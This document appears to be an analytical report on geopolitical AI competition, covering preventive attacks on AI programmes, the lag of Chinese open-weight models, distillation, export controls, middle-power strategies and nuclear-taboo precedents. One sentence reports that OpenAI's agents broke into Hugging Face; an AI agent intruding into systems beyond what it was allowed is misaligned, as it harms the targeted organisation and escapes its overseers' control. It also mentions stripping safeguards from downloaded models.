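| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Severe damage to the main enrichment sites | The Pentagon estimated one to two years |

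Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, before the end of the delay that the Pentagon had expected from their first campaign. A preventive attack can have a lasting effect. Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had few experts of its own. The United States and China have far more researchers, factories and money for AI than Syria had for its reactor, so they should recover more easily.

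A delay of a year could still matter more in AI than it did in these nuclear cases. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, which is Pimpale's estimate of the United States' lead over China. If an attack stopped the leader's progress for 12 months while the trailing state carried on, the trailing state would end up five months ahead. The former leader would then have the same reason to attack. If both sides lost 12 months, the original gap would return.

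The delay therefore helps most if the trailing state has a plan for using it, such as strengthening its networks or negotiating limits on both programmes. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects. If China raced ahead instead, he expects the United States would escalate. Judging by Osirak, an attack might also turn a largely commercial AI effort into a secret government project with more money and better protection.

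### Retaliation and the choice of attacker

Even a successful attack may not be worth the retaliation. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks American nuclear and conventional forces do much to deter a large attack on American AI infrastructure, and that China's forces do the same for China. These forces are less likely to deter a small attack, especially one the attacker expects to be able to deny.

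The leader may not be able to deter an attack by threatening equal damage to the trailing state's AI industry. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its opponent's more valuable one. The leader would then have to threaten something the trailing state valued more than its AI industry, and the trailing state might doubt that the leader would carry out such a threat.

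The trailing state also has less dangerous options. China might let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. Mueller points out that an attack would interfere with this strategy. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not think they are approaching a point of severe disadvantage. If so, China does not yet have the fear that would make an attack attractive. Russia may be more inclined to attack because, as Delaney notes, it has little chance of competing in AI.

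The leader might also attack, to protect its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely overall, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked and might hope that it would make an attack safer. Its target would also be a smaller programme that had not yet succeeded. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack earlier, against a stronger opponent and on the basis of a forecast.

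Nuclear history also gives reason to doubt that attacks would be frequent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the fact that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s to show how strong the temptation can be, but the United States did not attack. States did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed state might therefore be readier to attack the AI programme of a middle power than that of a rival superpower.

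### Ways to avert an attack

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can really do, so a false alarm could lead to an attack while a real danger might not. The newsletter Import AI similarly concludes from a later version of the RAND study that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that researchers who explain the power of future AI to governments may make those governments more willing to attack.

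Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military. This is hard for the United States, because companies seeking investment have good reason to make bold predictions and the government has comparatively little influence on the discussion. He groups the other ways to prevent an attack by how they affect the attacker's decision.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leader can hide or harden its data centres, intercept incoming weapons, and spread the work across several sites so that no single loss stops it. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and a rival can choose whichever target remains weak. Protection also deters an attack only if attacking involves some risk or expense. A hacker who risks almost nothing may keep trying even with a tiny chance of success. Mueller counts pre-emptive strikes on the rival's offensive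 forces as protection too, though these could start the war the leader wants to avoid.

The leader can threaten to punish an attack, so that a rival expects to lose more by attacking. This can be cheaper than protecting hundreds of sites, since the leader already has armed forces. But the leader must be able to identify the attacker, and a threat to start a major war over a damaged cooling system is hard to believe. A precise red line makes the threat more credible, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Some analysts would put data centres near cities to make escalation look more likely after an attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting them far from cities.

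Reassurance reduces a rival's fear of what will happen if it doesn't attack. Mueller's example of this fear is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. The leading state can offer joint research, access to some of its technology, or more openness about its plans. These rewards work best if they continue for as long as the rival behaves well, because a one-off reward gives it no reason to hold back afterwards. The commitment problem also applies here, since the rival may doubt that the rewards will continue once the leading state no longer needs its cooperation.

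These approaches can conflict. A leader that buries its data centres to protect them may look as if it is preparing to escape mutual vulnerability, but leaving them exposed to reassure its rival makes an attack easier. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also improve the rival's weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors put more weight on mutual vulnerability, while Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and to make their own harder to disrupt.

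Mazarr's approach seems safer if AI improves gradually, because neither side has to decide when to strike, and spare capacity and quick repairs don't threaten anyone. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience for similar reasons. But if one state were about to gain a decisive lead, making its AI programme more resilient would remove its rival's last chance to prevent that lead, so the rival might attack before the protection was complete.

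Some measures help whichever view is right. Better methods for tracing cyberattacks make threats of punishment more believable and reduce the chance of blaming the wrong country. Mueller also recommends that the United States and China discuss risks they both fear. Agreement on a few of these could make the future look less threatening to the state that expects to fall behind, though it would not solve the commitment problem.

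## Can a trailing state catch up or draw on outside help?

A trailing state that decides against attacking the leader's AI programme can try to close the gap by developing or copying better models, or by relying on an ally's strength. A state that catches up in AI has to keep improving to stay level, unlike the Soviet Union after its first nuclear test.

### How far behind are the followers?

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The best American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters and customers use the model over the internet. Analysts therefore often judge how far China trails by comparing the best open models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability.

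The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in July for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving two Chinese models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The gap had narrowed from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

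AISI did not predict that the gap between open and closed models would stay narrow. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and no open model had yet matched them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on cyber tasks, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened again.

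A follower's benchmark scores can make it look closer than it is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the model on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat the open model GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models, which averaged about 76 per cent. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open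 model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Developers can prepare a model for public tests, whether or not they mean to, which may make open models look closer to the leading ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private figures may overstate it if the testers ran the Chinese models through outside providers that degraded them.

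### What a lag of a few months means

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. The leader's model can handle tasks twice as long as the model of a follower four months behind. If the follower is seven months behind, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as long.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
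|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–5 | 2–2.4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | Almost 7 | About 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Amodei, most dangerous cyber capabilities, May 2026 | 6–12 | 2.8–8 |

The same lag leaves a trailing state much further behind when progress is fast. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months, a lag of four to seven months would mean the leader's AI could complete tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the trailing state's could. If it doubled every two months, those tasks would be 4 to 11 times as long.

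A lag in months also counts only how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, so it can miss a large jump the leader has made since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, matching an American model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60. Epoch AI's average gap of four months likewise corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

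These figures don't show whether a lead is decisive, because many military tasks require a minimum level of capability. For example, GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched about ten weeks earlier, could not. A short lag could therefore be very dangerous if only the leader's model can do the task. If both models can do it, or neither can, a much longer lag may hardly matter. The leader also needs weapons and trained crews to make use of its models.

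A model that trails the frontier can still be useful in a conflict. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Such models can also be used to attack. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were published but before they reached users. A trailing state with such a model could do considerable harm to the leader's civilian networks, even if it could not break into the leader's best-protected ones.

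The gap in ability could grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. Suppose a leader four months ahead starts to improve 1.9 times as fast, the speedup METR estimated for Anthropic. The follower speeds up by the same amount once its models reach the level at which the leader's acceleration began. That takes the follower four months, during which the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 7.6 months at the old rate. The follower is still four months behind, but the leader can handle tasks 3.7 times as long as the follower can, up from twice as long. If the follower never speeds up, perhaps because it has too few chips to run thousands of AI researchers, the lag in months keeps growing too.

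*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) extends this reasoning to argue that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the state with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow until it becomes decisive. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, accepts that middle powers could never catch up with a system that rapidly improved itself. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a similar process in the economy, in which a temporary lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance.

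The leader stays ahead only if its faster research outweighs everything its rivals learn from it. AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, and factories take years to build. A follower also saves time because the leader has already shown which ideas work.

### Copying the leader's models

Downloading an open-weight model is the easiest way to imitate a leader. A state can run the model on its own computers, adapt it to military work and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Running it may also be cheap. AISI estimates that a long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude, although extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

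The drawback of relying on open models is that the companies behind them may stop releasing them. Meta and Alibaba have both shown signs of moving towards closed models. If they stopped, the state would keep the versions it had downloaded but would fall further behind each month.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how well companies can do with a tenth of their competitors' computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Poorer companies might invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek has, but richer ones can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much.

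Poorer companies can also reproduce others' breakthroughs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working meanwhile. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas, especially if the follower publishes its models.

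Training on a rival's outputs probably helps more. The follower sends many questions to a leading model and trains its own model on the answers, a method often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 and several smaller models trained on its answers. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 per cent for R1. On difficult science questions, it scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent on the same questions.

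Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders' general ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. The savings may be much larger for a single narrow skill. This matters for military competition because a state that wants to recognise tanks or translate intercepted messages doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

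The leader can make distillation harder by restricting access to its best models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on browser exploits. This is plausible, since closed models usually refuse to write such attacks for ordinary customers, which leaves a follower little to learn from.

Spies could get around these restrictions. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked for Chinese firms. A thief who took a model's trained parameters would gain more. A model with a trillion parameters might take up one terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive or takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. The thief would have the leader's model but might not know how to build its successor.

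### Computing power

A state that has copied or stolen a model still needs chips to run it. If the leader can run 100,000 copies at once and the trailing state only 10,000, then with the same model the leader can search ten times as much code for flaws in a day, or give its automated researchers ten times as many problems.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent computers abroad through cloud services, or buy Chinese chips, which are less advanced and in short supply. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale and China can't expand chip production quickly. Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, has suggested that the gap may be widening. Epoch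 AI is less sure about the longer term, when China might produce enough good chips of its own.

Export controls can slow a trailing state without stopping it, but they also give it a strong reason to build an industry that the leader can't cut off. The delay may be worth far more to the leader than the lost business if its lead becomes decisive within a few years, but if AI progresses slowly, the leader may have created a competitor.

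### Can armed forces absorb what they copy?

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a technology is often harder than inventing or acquiring it. A state needs enough money for the new system, and its armed forces must be willing to change how they train, promote and fight. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise around pilots instead of gunners, so few navies ever operated large carriers well. Suicide bombing was cheap, but long-established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA did not adopt it, while newer groups with fewer habits to break did.

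In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that trailing states struggle even to build modern weapons, which have become too complex to copy from plans and samples alone. Much of the necessary knowledge is held by engineers who have spent years fixing faults that nobody wrote down. Before the First World War, Germany began building its own version of the British battleship *Dreadnought* within about a year of the ship's completion. By contrast, China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service twelve years after the American F-22, initially with Russian engines, despite extensive Chinese espionage against American aircraft programmes.

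The two theories disagree about a rich state with flexible armed forces. Horowitz would expect it to adopt most innovations it can afford. Gilli and Gilli would expect it to struggle for decades if its industry has never built anything similar, even if its generals are willing. The theories also differ on espionage, which Gilli and Gilli consider of limited use because a state can't steal another's experience.

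AI fits both theories in part. A model's parameters are a complete product, and a copy works exactly as well as the original, so Horowitz's account fits software better, particularly since companies have already paid to develop it for civilian customers. Gilli and Gilli's argument is stronger for the machines that make advanced chips, drones that have to survive jamming, and the skill of training the next model. A trailing state might therefore copy a leader's AI within months but still take many years to make the hardware it needs.

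Slow adoption can also hold back the leader. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported that technology chiefs at American government agencies lacked clear directions on how to get Anthropic's Mythos model and use it on their networks. Suppose the leader takes a year to put a new model into service, while a rival four months behind takes two months. The trailing state would be ahead in practice, because its forces would be using the equivalent of the leader's models from six months ago while the leader's forces used technology that was a year old.

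### Protection and support from a patron

Horowitz expects states that can't adopt an innovation to look for alternatives, including allies. A formal guarantee offers the most help, because the patron promises to fight. NATO has held since 2014 that a serious enough cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but its members would decide case by case.

A weak ally can't be certain that the patron would keep such a promise. French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris, which helped to justify a French nuclear force. A rival with a large AI lead could add to such doubts by threatening the patron's own cities with blackouts. Glenn Snyder also argued that an ally that stays close to its patron to avoid abandonment is more likely to end up in the patron's wars. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged American data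 centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

Ukraine has had no security guarantee, but it has received many other kinds of help since 2022. A week before the Russian invasion, its parliament changed the law so the government could store its data on foreign cloud services. Microsoft later reported that an early Russian missile attack hit a government data centre after Ukraine had moved important systems to computers elsewhere in Europe. SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian units in contact. Western governments supplied artillery, air defences and money. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that Ukraine relied on the United States to provide or confirm the coordinates for most of its strikes with American rocket launchers.

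This help let Ukraine use capabilities it could not have built during the war. It also gave foreigners a say in how Ukraine fought. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian warships.

Ukraine's dependence on outside help became clearer in 2025. On 28 February, President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in front of journalists at the White House. The United States suspended arms deliveries on 3 March and had stopped sharing intelligence by 5 March. The satellite company Maxar then cut off Ukrainian users' access to a US government service that supplied its images. The United States lifted the suspension on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

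During that week, Russian troops advanced quickly in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine held territory, and recaptured the town of Sudzha soon afterwards. Ukraine's supply lines there had been deteriorating for weeks, so it is unclear how much difference the suspension made. France kept sharing its own intelligence, but European states had far fewer satellites than the United States.

A trailing state can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, because the supplier can't recall it, but the developer of a closed model can switch it off at any time. Military aid to Ukraine had the same difference. Ukraine could keep firing shells that had already arrived, but it could not store up the next week's warnings of missile launches.

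### Who gets restricted models?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. At first, only the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American companies and organisations could use it. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the company extended access in June to organisations in 15 more countries, raising the total to about 200. Australia's signals intelligence agency confirmed that the Australian government was included.

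The *Financial Times* reported that the other countries included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Some of this access may have gone to companies rather than governments. Most of the countries are American allies, and Anthropic chose participants that needed to protect essential services or widely used software. By then the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so early access gave these countries a chance to repair their networks before attackers had similar tools.

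Anthropic also planned to keep user data for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack, and promised not to train on it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A foreign government that used the model to search its own systems for weaknesses might therefore leave a temporary record of them with an American company.

The American government soon showed that it could overrule the company. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, though its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's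 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes an official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the order.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, which Fatimah (2026) describes as American in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called them "trusted partners" in a letter quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day with government approval for each client, according to Hindustan Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026).

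The interruption lasted less than three weeks and happened in peacetime, but it still alarmed US allies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the frustration of European and other allied officials at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. A state that relied on one of these models for network defence would have lost it overnight through no fault of its own.

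### The choices of middle powers

Most states can't hope to lead in AI, and many worry about both the United States and China. Writers call the stronger ones middle powers, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition. Middle powers include the members of the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that such countries should develop advanced AI together. They describe a dilemma between dependency and weakness. If a country adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier can exploit it, but if it avoids them, it may fall behind economically and militarily.

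| Choice | What the state hopes to gain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the leader | The best models and military protection | The leader withdraws them or raises its demands |
| Join the leader's rival | Cheaper technology and another source of weapons | Weaker models, and retaliation by the leader |
| Pool resources with others | Models that no superpower can switch off | The project is too slow or too small |
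| Hold a chokepoint | Something to bargain with | Customers build a substitute |

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country shape and use AI in its own interests. It also describes the attractions of full alignment, in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This spares the state the expense of specialising in part of the supply chain or combining with other middle powers.

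A trailing state can get technology from the leader's rival more easily than military protection. Chinese open-weight models cost much less to run than the best American ones, and anyone can download them without promising anything to Beijing. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht fears that middle powers that underestimate AI progress could come to depend on America's adversaries without planning to. But China's only formal mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, so a state that left the American side might get Chinese technology without a defence commitment to replace the one it lost.

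Countries have pooled their resources successfully before. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. But Airbus, which European governments founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Such a delay would matter more in AI, because a model can be out of date within a year, while an airliner stays useful for decades. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the data centres and, unlike CERN's members, on who may use the model for military purposes.

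A smaller form of pooling may be more practical. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers make binding commitments to buy from each other's companies. A firm with several governments as reliable customers could borrow more easily and would collect data from real use. The scheme could operate partly within Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, so members would not have to break with Washington. They would still lack a leading general model of their own.

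A few states hold chokepoints, parts of the supply chain that others can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI needs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that these three states could delay a superpower's AI programme. But it expects the superpowers to develop their own supply chains within a handful of years, and using a chokepoint would give them a reason to do so faster.

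A state rarely has complete control over a chokepoint. The Netherlands has yielded to American pressure to keep ASML's best machines from China since 2019, because the machines contain American technology and the Dutch depend on the United States for defence. Cheap energy is another source of leverage, which Chatham House attributes mainly to the Gulf states. Canada, Sweden and Finland can offer cool climates, which reduce data centres' power needs. These give a state less leverage than ASML's machines do, since a developer that dislikes the terms in one cold country can go to another.

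China has used a chokepoint of its own with some success. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to more Chinese companies. A trailing state with a strong enough chokepoint can therefore gain time, though few other states have one that matters as much to the leader.

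Some states avoid a clear choice between the superpowers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which delay decisions, side with different powers on different issues and act as go-betweens. Atlas Institute (2025) describes Singapore as a meeting place where companies and researchers can work together without provoking either superpower, but thinks few countries could copy it in full. This approach preserves a state's options while the superpowers compete for its favour, but it becomes less useful if one of them wins.

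### Dependence on a dominant patron

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls an alliance with the likely winner of the AI race a "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rivals. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty, even though nobody could force it to and the ally would have "absolutely no recourse". Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy.

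If each of the four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the wager would succeed only 24 per cent of the time. That figure makes the wager look worse than it is, because war and loss of control would hurt a neutral state as well. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the patron would respect its ally, a 10 per cent chance that the patron's rival would respect that ally, and a 40 per cent chance that either would respect a neutral state. The allied state would then come through safely about 25 per cent of the time and the neutral state about 20 per cent, so the wager can be the best option available even if it will probably fail.

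*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful about dependence. It argues that middle powers would find it very hard to catch up by developing the most advanced AI themselves, and that they could instead offer AI companies sites for secure data centres in return for guaranteed access. Competition between the companies may keep prices low, and most of the factories, workers and customers that make AI valuable are outside the United States. A large share of the economic gains might therefore go to countries that only use the technology.

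Managed dependence makes sense if AI progress is gradual. The patron still needs its allies' chips, markets and military bases, so it has something to lose by mistreating them. If one company raises its prices, a government can buy from another. But competition between American companies is little help when a single government can restrict them all, as the order of 12 June shows.

A middle power gains some leverage by hosting data centres, because it could cut off their electricity or seize the chips. But the patron could move its work elsewhere, and the chips would be much less useful without the models. A government can reduce the danger of being cut off by keeping downloaded models as a reserve, training its own engineers and making sure that essential services can run without foreign software. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* points out that American developers keep their models' parameters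 and rent out access, which gives them and their country leverage. A guarantee of access is therefore worth more if it includes a copy of the model that the buyer can run itself, though developers have good reason to refuse this for models with dangerous cyber capabilities.

An ally's chips, bases and goodwill would not protect it from a patron with a true decisive strategic advantage, because the patron would no longer need them from anyone. The ally would face the same commitment problem that can drive rivals to preventive war, but would be unable to fight. It has the most bargaining power while the patron still needs its help to get ahead, so it should ask then for whatever it wants to keep.

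## Can norms and agreements restrain the leading state?

A trailing state that can neither match the leader nor safely attack it may still hope that rules will hold the leader back. The most encouraging precedent is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against enemies that couldn't retaliate.

### The nuclear taboo

Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this record. That fear helps explain why the United States never attacked the Soviet Union, but not why it didn't use nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991. In her account, American leaders gradually came to see nuclear weapons as shameful to use, partly because of pressure from protest movements and foreign governments. Some leaders resented this. Minutes of a March 1953 White House meeting record that President Eisenhower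 and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed.

The same record also fits a more practical explanation, that nuclear weapons weren't needed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had a small team study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He later wrote that striking even one armoured division dispersed in the desert would have required a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. The United States could win without them, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had needed them.

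Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the nuclear taboo in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They showed a sample of Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both kinds had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45 per cent chance, about 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. A firm taboo would have kept both figures low. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared a precedent that might encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

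Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents a harsher question in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel, and the United States had invaded. The president could march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Respondents read different versions of the bombing option.

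| Attack on Mashhad | Expected civilian deaths | Share who preferred it to the march |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

Raising the number of deaths twentyfold reduced support for the nuclear attack by only eight percentage points. The gap between the first and last rows suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such, but too few to produce a majority against the attack.

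These respondents answered a hypothetical question and would not have to live with the result. Reid Pauly (2018) studied American war games from the Cold War and found that officials and experts were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. The taboo may therefore be stronger among the people who would make the decision. But a trailing state can't rely on the leading state's voters to enforce it. The experiments suggest that support for a prohibition weakens when breaking it becomes useful, and a decisive AI lead would make many prohibitions useful to break.

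### What could an AI norm prohibit?

Thomas Schelling observed that states at war find it easier to keep to a simple limit than a complicated one. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would require them to agree on how much and where. A ban on nuclear use is equally simple, and everyone would notice a breach. Military AI involves no single act comparable to using a nuclear weapon, so a norm would have to forbid particular uses.

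If the trailing state has nuclear weapons, a ban on attacking nuclear command systems would protect its most important defence. The leader has some reason to accept such a ban, because a rival that fears losing contact with its missile crews may let them launch without orders. Two Cold War agreements are partial precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once if they detected interference with their warning systems that might lead to nuclear war. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance with arms control.

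A hacker who only wants to read messages may enter a command system in the same way as one who plans to block a launch order, and a victim who discovers the intrusion may not be able to tell which the hacker intends. Some radars and satellites also serve conventional forces, so restraint would require the leader to spare useful targets in an ordinary war.

Autonomous killing is harder to define. Some Ukrainian drones already steer themselves to a target that the pilot has chosen. A drone that also chose its own target might look identical from the ground, and engineers could add that ability with a software update. A ban on autonomous killing would also leave much of the leader's advantage intact, because an army whose officers approve every strike can still use AI to find targets faster than its enemy.

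States already have a norm against attacks on civilian networks, but it has worked poorly. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. That same day, hackers caused a power cut in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

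A narrower agreement worked somewhat better. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The security company FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. The United States had threatened sanctions before the agreement, and few trailing states could put similar pressure on the leading state.

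### The rules that exist

Most governments support limits on autonomous weapons, but the states most likely to lead in the technology do not consistently support such limits. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. The United States voted for both, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing a third, which still passed in committee by 156 votes to 5. The resolutions are not binding and mainly call for more discussion of the dangers.

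The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Under it, armed forces should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that an early draft also called for human control over decisions on nuclear use, but the published text does not mention nuclear weapons.

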